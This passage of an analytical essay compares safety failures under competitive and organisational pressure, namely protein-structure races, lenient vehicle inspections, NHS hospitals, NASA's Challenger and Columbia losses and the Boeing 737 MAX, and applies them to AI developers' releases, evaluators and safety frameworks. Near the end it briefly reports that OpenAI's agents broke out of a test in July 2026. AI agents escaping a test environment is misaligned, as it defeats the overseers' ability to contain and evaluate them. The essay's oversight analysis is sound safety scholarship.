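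Accounting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the quality gap by only about 10%, which suggests the gap doesn't arise mainly because promising proteins are harder to solve. The same senior scientists also did worse work on their more promising proteins, so the gap doesn't arise only because careless scientists choose promising proteins.

Hill and Stein's best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that determine the structures of a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have less reason to fear a rival. On the least promising proteins, the quality of their work was about the same as that of other laboratories. The more promising the protein, the faster the other laboratories worked, while the structural-genomics groups took slightly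 longer. Quality also fell faster with promise in the other laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference in quality, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition.

Hill and Stein consider this estimate conservative. Quality also fell somewhat with promise in the public groups, perhaps because those groups feel some competition too. But the comparison assumes that any hidden difficulty rises with promise equally for both kinds of team, and the public groups mostly worked on smaller, less studied proteins. Structures from actual races were also hardly worse than the rest, which is a bigger problem for their argument. Hill and Stein reply that a team may rush for fear of a rival who never appears, so actual races are a poor measure of the pressure a team felt.

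A survey experiment avoids the problem of harder proteins. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on average on a list of six precautions. A wider survey of 8,237 scientists in ten fields gave similar results. The projects were imaginary, and only about a tenth of the structural biologists invited took part. Still, the answers suggest that scientists facing a rival expect to cut their time on a project much more than their care.

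Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving proteins again, usually from a new crystal. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, though the upper figure counts every repeated structure, including those no better than the original.

### Lenient vehicle inspections

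In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions for the state. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can compete for customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. An owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the following year, and the garage then loses repair work worth far more than the test fee. A lenient test benefits the owner but exposes everyone nearby to more pollution.

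In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. After accounting for each car's model, age and mileage and for the area, they found that each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Because 93% of cars pass anyway, that increase equals slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail. The first nearby rival appeared to matter about three times as much as this average. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had a rival within 0.2 miles.

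Areas with many testing stations could differ from areas with few in other ways, so the researchers also checked cases where competition should have had little or no effect. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or a utility's vans, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.

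The strongest check comes from a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the car's internal self-checks, which take many miles of driving to complete. The test allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so the trick was harder to use on newer cars. Each additional nearby rival was associated with a rise of 0.25 percentage points in the pass rate for the older cars and almost no rise for the newer ones. If the cause were better maintenance by drivers in crowded areas, the effect would probably appear in the newer cars too.

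Bennett and colleagues also argue that new stations lead the race to the bottom, but their estimates support this only in the areas with the most stations. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate more at new stations than at established ones. With no rivals nearby, though, new stations' pass rate was almost one percentage point lower. A new station would therefore need more than four close rivals to become more lenient than an established one, and the average station had 1.6.

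Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from pass rates and did not observe it directly. They accept that they cannot prove causation, because owners choose where to open a station. State inspectors did monitor the stations. They carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, some of them undercover, and 66 stations lost their licences that year.

### Better care in English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS), which treats patients free of charge, provides contrary evidence. Before 2006, local public agencies bargained with hospitals over price and quantity, and doctors sent patients to whichever hospitals were available. A reform that year gave every patient a choice of five hospitals and, according to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, replaced negotiated prices with regulated ones. To attract more patients, hospitals then had to offer care that patients or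 their doctors would prefer.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many competitors within reach of their patients with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of any lasting difference between the two groups and of any change that affected all hospitals equally. Where the reform created more scope for competition, patients became less likely to die and left hospital sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

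The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the reform. Hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in cities, so any other improvement in urban care during the same period would look like a benefit of competition. The study also can't fully separate the effect of patient choice from the effect of regulated prices, because hospitals were subject to both.

An earlier experiment in the same health service suggests that the prices mattered. In the 1990s the government also encouraged hospitals to compete, but for contracts with public purchasers. In *Competition and Quality*, Burgess, Gossage and Propper used death rates after heart attacks to measure quality, and found that more competition appeared to go with worse care. Propper worked on both studies, so the conflicting findings are not simply a disagreement between rival research teams. A likely explanation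 is that purchasers could see the price much more easily than they could judge how many patients died because of poor care. A hospital could then win contracts by offering a lower price and saving on care that the purchaser could not observe.

### Who judges quality, and what they want

Fixed prices alone don't make competition beneficial, since New York fixed the price of vehicle tests too. They only shift competition from price to whatever else customers value, which is survival for patients but a pass for many car owners. Competition improves quality when the people choosing between competitors can see quality, want it and reward it.

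| Case | Who chooses or rewards | What they can see and want | Result of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Journals and other scientists | An important result, published first | Lower quality |
| New York vehicle tests | Car owners | A pass | More lenient tests |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Public purchasers | A low price | Apparently more deaths after heart attacks |
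| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients and their doctors | Good care | Fewer deaths |

Protein science is the least obvious of the three cases, because specialists can look up a structure's quality scores. But being able to check quality does little good if most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first.

Broader research also finds that competition can restrain companies. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. After misbehaving, firms lost ground in their markets, but the loss was significant only where they faced competition. This makes sense if customers hear about the misconduct and dislike it, but New York's car owners had no reason to dislike it. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that even a market with many small firms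 need not be prone to misconduct, for example if firms respond to new rivals by specialising.

### Customers, outsiders and evaluators in AI

Some harms from AI fall on the customer, and for these the market resembles the English hospital market after 2006. A software company can try two similarly priced models on its own code and keep the one that makes fewer mistakes. It also doesn't want an AI agent that deletes its files or leaks its data, so competition should encourage developers to prevent such failures. Competition works less well for faults that are rare or hard to notice, because customers who can't detect them have to rely on published tests, whose rankings conflict.

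Harm to outsiders is closer to the New York case. A biologist with innocent questions gains from looser safeguards and bears almost none of the added risk that a stranger will use the same model to make a weapon. Customers complain only about the harmless requests that safeguards block, so competition for customers rewards a developer for blocking fewer of them. The developer may do this by building a more accurate filter, which would not harm outsiders, or by letting more dangerous requests through. Customers would have trouble telling which the developer had done and would have little reason to find out.

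The timing of AI releases has more in common with protein science, since safety testing takes time and a rival may launch first. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists rush more when the first team's reward is much larger than the second's. By that logic, the pressure to rush a single AI release may be modest, because rivals now catch up quickly. A developer that expects a future lead to become permanent would have a stronger reason to rush, because it would expect a far larger reward for being first.

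Biologists could also repair most of the damage by determining a protein's structure again. An AI developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that others have downloaded, and a later release wouldn't undo a catastrophe.

Structural biologists once limited the rush through an informal custom. A team that had grown a crystal would announce it, and other teams usually let that team finish the structure. Hill and Stein report that this custom became too difficult to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. AI has few leading developers, which should make a similar understanding easier to enforce. But they are all pursuing much the same goal, and nobody can reserve it for one company as biologists reserved a protein for one team.

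The New York study may be most useful for thinking about outside evaluators. If developers can choose who assesses their models, and evaluators need developers' money or access, a strict evaluator risks losing work to a lenient one. The analogy has limits, because there are few AI evaluators and a reputation for leniency could make their reports worthless to governments and the public, whereas a car owner needs only the certificate. Still, the results from stations that tested only their own fleets suggest that the pressure comes from customers who can leave. A regulator could remove that pressure by assigning evaluators to developers. The results for newer cars suggest that designing tests with less room for manipulation would also help. For an AI developer, that would mean stating before a test which results count as crossing a threshold, as Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to do for biological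 weapons.

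## NASA and the Challenger and Columbia decisions

NASA lost two space shuttles to faults that its engineers had already seen on earlier flights. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. All seven astronauts aboard each shuttle died. NASA had no market rival racing it to fly people in reusable spacecraft, so the accidents help separate the effects of competition from those of how an organisation handles warnings.

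### Damage to the booster seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in Utah from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, one as a backup. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 mainly for its low cost, although NASA's evaluators had ranked the company last of four bidders on design and development.

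The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the accident to the design of these joints. It describes a 1977 test in which pressure inside a booster bent the joint open instead of pressing it shut. Marshall's engineers called the design unacceptable, but Thiokol's engineers expected no serious problem, and the basic design stayed the same. By the end of 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint opened, and they listed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA headquarters then waived the rule that required a backup, and many managers continued to rely on the second ring.

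Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, they raised the amount of damage they would accept.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | The first erosion of a ring, 0.053 inches deep | Left it out of the next top-level flight review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted that more erosion might follow |
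| January 1985, at 53°F, the coldest launch so far | Soot past the first ring in two joints between segments, and heat damage to a second ring | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | In a joint at the nozzle, a first ring that never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and erosion of the second ring | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

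The 1984 decision was based on a calculation that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and a laboratory test in which a ring with a 0.095-inch cut still sealed. That left a margin of about 5%. The damage from April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Marshall said this was because the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed, and the leak test before launch had been too gentle to reveal a faulty ring.

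Marshall therefore raised the pressure of the leak test on the nozzle joint, as it had already done for the joints between segments. But the test air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and hot gas then came through the holes. As the test pressure on the nozzle joint rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knowingly accepted this side effect because they wanted to be sure the rings were in place. This is a small example of Perrow's point that a safety measure can create a new hazard.

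### The night of 27 January 1986

High winds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA rescheduled the launch for the next morning. Forecasters expected about 22°F (−6°C) overnight and 26°F at launch time.

Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon and agreed that the cold was dangerous. Cold stiffens rubber, so a cold O-ring is slower to fill the gap as the joint opens. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. A ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes. In a booster, the seal had to form within a fraction of a second.

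At 8:45 that evening, the engineers presented their case by telephone to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, described the soot from the January 1985 flight and said that using a cold ring was like plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended delaying the launch until the seals were at 53°F or warmer.

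George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, argued that the data did not change the case for flying. He cited two laboratory tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. He also objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. By his own account, he may have added that such a limit could delay the launch until April.

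Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the sketches and photographs again and gave up when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked everyone on the call whether they disagreed, and nobody spoke.

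Normally Thiokol had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready. This time, Lund told the Rogers Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he had noticed the change only days later. The reversal mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. An unexplained problem with a seal is a reason to wait when the contractor must prove that a launch is safe, but not when it must prove that the launch is unsafe. Even an engineer with perfect foresight might not have met the new standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out at a hearing that an engineer who had proved that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

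The next morning, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because nobody knew where the ice on the launch tower would go. NASA's managers did not take this as an objection to launching. The Commission found that Rockwell's advice was ambiguous and that the ice played no part in the accident, but it noted that NASA again seemed to want proof that launching was unsafe.

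Challenger lifted off at 11:38 with its seals at about 31°F. Hot gas burned through a joint in the right booster.

### The flights left out of the comparison

During the call, Boisjoly argued that the coldest flight had the worst soot leak. Someone replied that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Both claims were true, and together they made temperature look unimportant.

Seven earlier flights had damage in the joints between segments, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest had three damaged rings and the warmest had two, so a chart of these seven flights shows a shallow U with no clear trend. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints that chart beside one that includes the undamaged flights, almost all of which cluster at the warm end. The Rogers Commission counted damage on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or below.

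Estimating how the chance of damage changed with temperature requires data from both damaged and undamaged flights. People left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights gave no information about damage. One flight's boosters sank, which leaves 23 flights with known results. Seven of these had damage, including the four coldest. If temperature made no difference and the damage were scattered at random, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven only about once in 250 times.

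The leak tests, rather than the cold, could explain the damage, since all four cold flights came after the test pressure was raised. Among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, damage appeared on all 4 cold ones and on 2 of the 11 warm ones. If temperature had no effect, all 4 cold flights would be among the 6 damaged ones about once in 90 times. Limiting the comparison to these flights weakens the evidence against launching in the cold, but it is still strong enough that a careful person would have wanted a warmer day.

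In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley carried out a full analysis of the 23 flights before the accident. They estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% probability of a catastrophic failure in one of these joints, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut this to about 2%, still a serious risk from a single type of joint. The 31°F estimate is uncertain because it extends a trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. The engineers did not have this analysis the night before the launch, but they did have the flight history, and the Commission concluded that a careful look at it would have revealed the link with cold.

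### Managers' and engineers' estimates of failure

Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, found that estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

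The gap also appeared when Feynman asked about the main engines alone. Marshall's engineers put the risk of failure at 1 in 300, while their managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's engineers were also far more optimistic than Marshall's, so the division was not simply between engineers and managers.

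NASA's officials defended their low estimate of the shuttle's failure rate by arguing that, because it carried people, its probability of success was necessarily close to 1. Feynman found it unclear whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials had not calculated their estimate from past failures. A safety officer who did use past failures counted 121 in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that a mature design built with special care might have a failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000.

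He also disputed the claim that the seals had a "safety factor of three", which was based on erosion having gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Engineers give a bridge a safety factor so that it can carry an unexpected load without cracking. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

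The shuttle's later record fits the more pessimistic risk estimates better. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* reports two fatal accidents in 113 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of two or more losses in 113 flights would have been about 31%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that probability would have been less than one in a million.

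### Vaughan's explanation and the knowing gamble

One explanation for Challenger is that managers understood the danger and launched anyway because delay was costly. Sociologists call this the "amoral calculator" view. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the Rogers Commission similarly found that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice against launching to please a major customer.

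Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch sincerely thought it was safe, because years of ordinary decisions had changed what they regarded as normal. When engineers found eroded O-rings, they reported the damage, tested it, and found a reason why that much was tolerable, and the shuttle flew again. They then compared the next damaged O-ring with the new limit rather than the original design, which allowed no erosion. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because the reviews that should catch a problem are also where people agree to accept it.

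NASA's system for tracking faults strengthened the effect. Marshall did not log O-ring erosion as an anomaly if it was within the range seen on earlier flights, so each accepted case made the next one less likely to reach senior managers.

Structural secrecy, the other half of Vaughan's explanation, concerns what those senior managers could know. After the cold flight of January 1985, Marshall's managers received an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a risk. The version presented at the top-level review was one page long and did not mention temperature. Five days before the January 1986 launch, staff mistakenly marked the seal problem as closed in the tracking system.

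At about 11:30 on the night before the launch, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea but did not mention the argument that had just ended. Mulloy later explained that the seals were a matter for his own level, which had resolved it. He had told Marshall's director much the same at five on the morning of the launch. The launch director, the head of space flight at headquarters and Aldrich all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

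There is also good evidence for the harsher view. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a failed joint could cost lives. That October another Thiokol engineer began a report on the understaffed team working on the seals with the word "HELP!" Thiokol's managers received these warnings, so ignorance does not excuse them. But other facts are hard to reconcile with a knowing gamble. Mulloy had imposed the launch constraint and ordered a full review of past erosion. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the whole history of the damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flights at temperatures within past experience.

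Vaughan's account therefore explains the years of accepted O-ring erosion better than the view that managers knowingly gambled. It explains less about the evening before the launch, when the engineers refused to treat the risk as normal and managers, facing an unhappy customer, overruled them. The distinction affects the remedy, because a company can dismiss managers who gamble with lives, but if standards have drifted, the new managers will inherit them.

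### Columbia and the foam

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design did not allow for debris hitting the orbiter, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) concluded that foam may have come off on every mission. Large pieces from a ramp near the front of the tank had come off on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Shuttles hit by foam had always landed, and NASA came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

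In October 2002 a piece from this ramp hit one of the boosters. Managers chose not to classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly. They ordered a study instead, and the study's deadline slipped to after Columbia's launch.

About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, foam from the same ramp struck the front edge of its left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not see the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they made three separate requests for pictures of the orbiter in space, which the US military could have tried to take. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who had a requirement for pictures, did not find the engineers who wanted them, and ended the effort to get them. Some managers also saw no point in pictures because they believed nothing could be done about a damaged wing in orbit. The Board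 later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been very risky but might have been possible.

The burden of proof had reversed again. The engineers had to show that the wing was probably damaged before they could get the pictures they needed to show it. They turned to a computer model designed for pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller, and their doubts about it came through less clearly as the results were passed up to managers. During Columbia's re-entry, hot gas entered through a hole in the wing and destroyed the wing from the inside.

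Managers were also under pressure to keep to a schedule. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, after large cost overruns put the station's future in doubt. Managers in the programme received a screensaver that counted down to that date. Treating the October foam strike as a serious anomaly could have delayed the flights leading up to that launch.

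### Why the pattern returned after reform

NASA responded to the Challenger accident by redesigning the booster joint and creating a new safety office at headquarters. In 1988 it also invited an outside risk analyst to study the shuttle. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the head of the mission-safety office and some astronauts were already worried about the tiles that protected the orbiter from heat.

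These reforms fixed a part and changed the organisational structure, but they did not change how managers reasoned about a familiar fault. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff within the programme had stayed silent while the organisation tolerated foam problems without an adequate engineering reason. The Board also blamed continuing pressure from years of limited money and tight schedules, and held the White House and Congress partly responsible. It expected resistance inside NASA to its recommendations and had "no confidence" that other fixes would work without them.

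The Board's report describes both accidents as cases of normalised deviance, but it doesn't independently support Vaughan's theory because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The events themselves provide separate evidence, since a known fault, a run of safe landings and a demand for proof of danger occurred together twice in 17 years.

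Budgets and schedules were enough to produce this pattern without a race. Columbia shows this more clearly than Challenger, because it was on a science mission and no rival would have got ahead of NASA if managers had spent a day getting photographs. Challenger involved some competition, since Europe's Ariane rocket competed with the shuttle for satellite launches in the 1980s and Thiokol could lose its contract to another company. In July 1985 Boisjoly cited the risk of losing the contract as a reason to fix the seals quickly, but six months later Thiokol dismissed the same warning, partly because it wanted to keep NASA happy.

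### Four mechanisms and AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that frontier developers are prone to the same drift. They identify four mechanisms in the Challenger disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, then look for them in AI companies.

| Mechanism | At NASA | In AI companies, according to Barkett and colleagues |
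|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Launch dates and tight budgets | Competition makes safety tests look like delay |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles landed despite eroded seals and lost foam | Each release without a catastrophe makes the next easier to approve |
| Structural secrecy | Launch officials never heard Thiokol's objection | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
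| Erosion of independent oversight | Safety staff stayed silent | Companies write, run and enforce their own tests |

The evidence for the AI column is strongest on oversight, since developers write and judge their own thresholds, as Anthropic did for biological weapons. It is weaker on production pressure. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies just as it did at NASA, but one of the works they cite for this is the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which contains no observations of any company. Nobody has published testimony about who had to prove what at an AI release meeting, comparable to the testimony given to the Rogers Commission.

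As an example of structural secrecy, they cite safety researchers who resigned in public, including Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment. Such resignations are evidence of a serious disagreement, but a department head who loses an argument with the company's leaders has at least made the concern known to them, whereas Aldrich never learned that there was an argument. The warnings that OpenAI missed before its agents broke out of a test in July 2026 may be a closer parallel.

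A more basic objection is that all three cases ended in disaster, so they can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Suppose that 100 organisations run dangerous technologies, that three have a disaster, and that all three had the four mechanisms. If 60 of the other 97 also had them, an organisation with the mechanisms would face a risk of about 5%. If only three of the others had them, the risk would be 50%. Someone who studied only the three disasters could not tell these situations apart. The shuttle programme flew for years with eroding seals, and for many more with falling foam, before either destroyed an orbiter.

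Barkett and colleagues accept the point about frequency. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and organisations that have not failed rarely open their records in the same way. They claim only to show how the mechanisms operate, which is a fair defence of the method. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found such drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the more widespread drift is, the less well it predicts disaster, unless something else separates the organisations that fail. Finding drift in so many industries also leaves little support for their stronger claim that AI companies are predisposed to drift towards failure.

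They also concede that AI developers talk about their risks far more than NASA or Boeing did, but argue that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same. The Challenger accident supports this argument, because Marshall had stated in an official document three years earlier that a leaking joint could kill the crew.

Their proposals follow from the reversed burden of proof. A developer should need positive evidence of safety before each wider release, and managers who want to ship should not hold the authority to halt a release. Safety objections should receive a written answer and go to someone outside the chain of command. On 27 January 1986, sending objections outside the chain of command would have put the engineers' case in front of Aldrich. It might have helped less with Columbia, where managers never recognised the requests for pictures as an objection.

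Barkett and colleagues suggest detecting drift before a disaster by tracking how companies revise their safety frameworks. A company that is learning would change its rules after new safety information appears, while one whose standards are drifting would loosen them after competitors make moves. Anyone could begin this test now because the successive versions are public. But a rival's new model is often both a competitive threat and new information about what AI can do, so a company that rewrites its policy the following month could be responding to either.

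## Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Unlike NASA's shuttle programme, Boeing had a close rival, whose product shaped the 737 MAX from the start.

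The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation of Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Its tone is prosecutorial, but most of its findings come from Boeing's own emails and presentations.

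### An answer to Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told staff that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 because it was hard to make a business case for it.

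American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, changed Boeing's mind. That spring, American's chief executive called Boeing's to say that the airline was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July, American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft and promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s that Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August with commitments for 496 aircraft. An industry analyst estimated that fitting the 737 with new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

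Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Pilots who flew the previous model, the 737 NG, would take only a computer course before flying the MAX. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The MAX's chief engineer, Michael Teal, told the House Committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". Boeing announced in 2014 that pilots would not need simulator training, two years before the FAA provisionally agreed. The FAA expected the computer course to take about two hours.

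This goal affected the aircraft's equipment. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed to check the measured figure. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might lead to simulator training. Boeing also obtained an exception from the FAA's current rules on cockpit alerts. Most airliners designed since 1982 have a system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Boeing argued that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and warned in an internal presentation that it would also affect pilot training. Pilots in both crashes faced several warnings at once, and some experts think such a system might have reduced their confusion.

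Airlines could easily compare fuel bills and training costs but could not inspect the flight-control software. Like the English hospitals that competed on price in the 1990s, Boeing had the most to gain from improving what its customers could see.

### The growth of MCAS

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions, this made the nose more likely to rise, which can lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

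MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations when the nose pointed steeply upwards. In March 2016 Boeing's managers gave it more power at low speeds so that the aircraft would meet the FAA's requirements for handling near a stall. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the most MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it. If MCAS had compared the two sensors, it could have detected the disagreement and stayed off. Boeing instead relied on the pilots to recognise and counter a malfunction, and FAA guidance assumes they can respond within four seconds. Boeing's own staff had several reasons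 to doubt this assumption.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic" | At least six internal documents recorded the result, but the House Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff feared that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and training | They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system |
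| December 2015 | An employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS malfunction | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful version | Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, staff raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings | Colleagues discounted the concerns, and Boeing made only minor adjustments |

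Hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove mention of the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the more powerful version. Boeing was therefore relying on pilots to correct a system that most of them did not know existed. The House Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

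Teal approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had been slow to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he directly supervised. Each fact was known somewhere in the company but not to the person making the decision, which is the kind of structural secrecy Vaughan found at NASA.

The FAA's procedure also discouraged a fresh look at the whole aircraft. When a manufacturer modifies an approved design, the FAA examines the changes and the areas they affect. Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous model and mentioned MCAS only briefly. After the crashes, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had followed this procedure, but that the procedure did not adequately address how the changes would work together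 or affect the crew.

Experts disagree about whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary asked a wide range of specialists, who consistently said it would not. A Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect", because a new aircraft would have had to meet modern rules, including those on alerts. The engineer has a good point about the alerts, but even if the MAX had been certified as new, the FAA would have learned about MCAS mainly from Boeing.

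### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA has to approve every US airliner design, but it let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of approving the MAX, an arrangement called delegated certification. About 1,500 Boeing employees served as the FAA's "authorized representatives" and checked whether designs and tests met the agency's rules. Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior.

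The FAA was supposed to delegate routine items and keep those that were new or critical to safety. It initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks, or 32%. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%, and Boeing's staff had also taken over safety documents on MCAS that the FAA had at first kept. The FAA needed to know which features were new to decide well what to delegate, but Boeing had decided to present MCAS as part of an older system.

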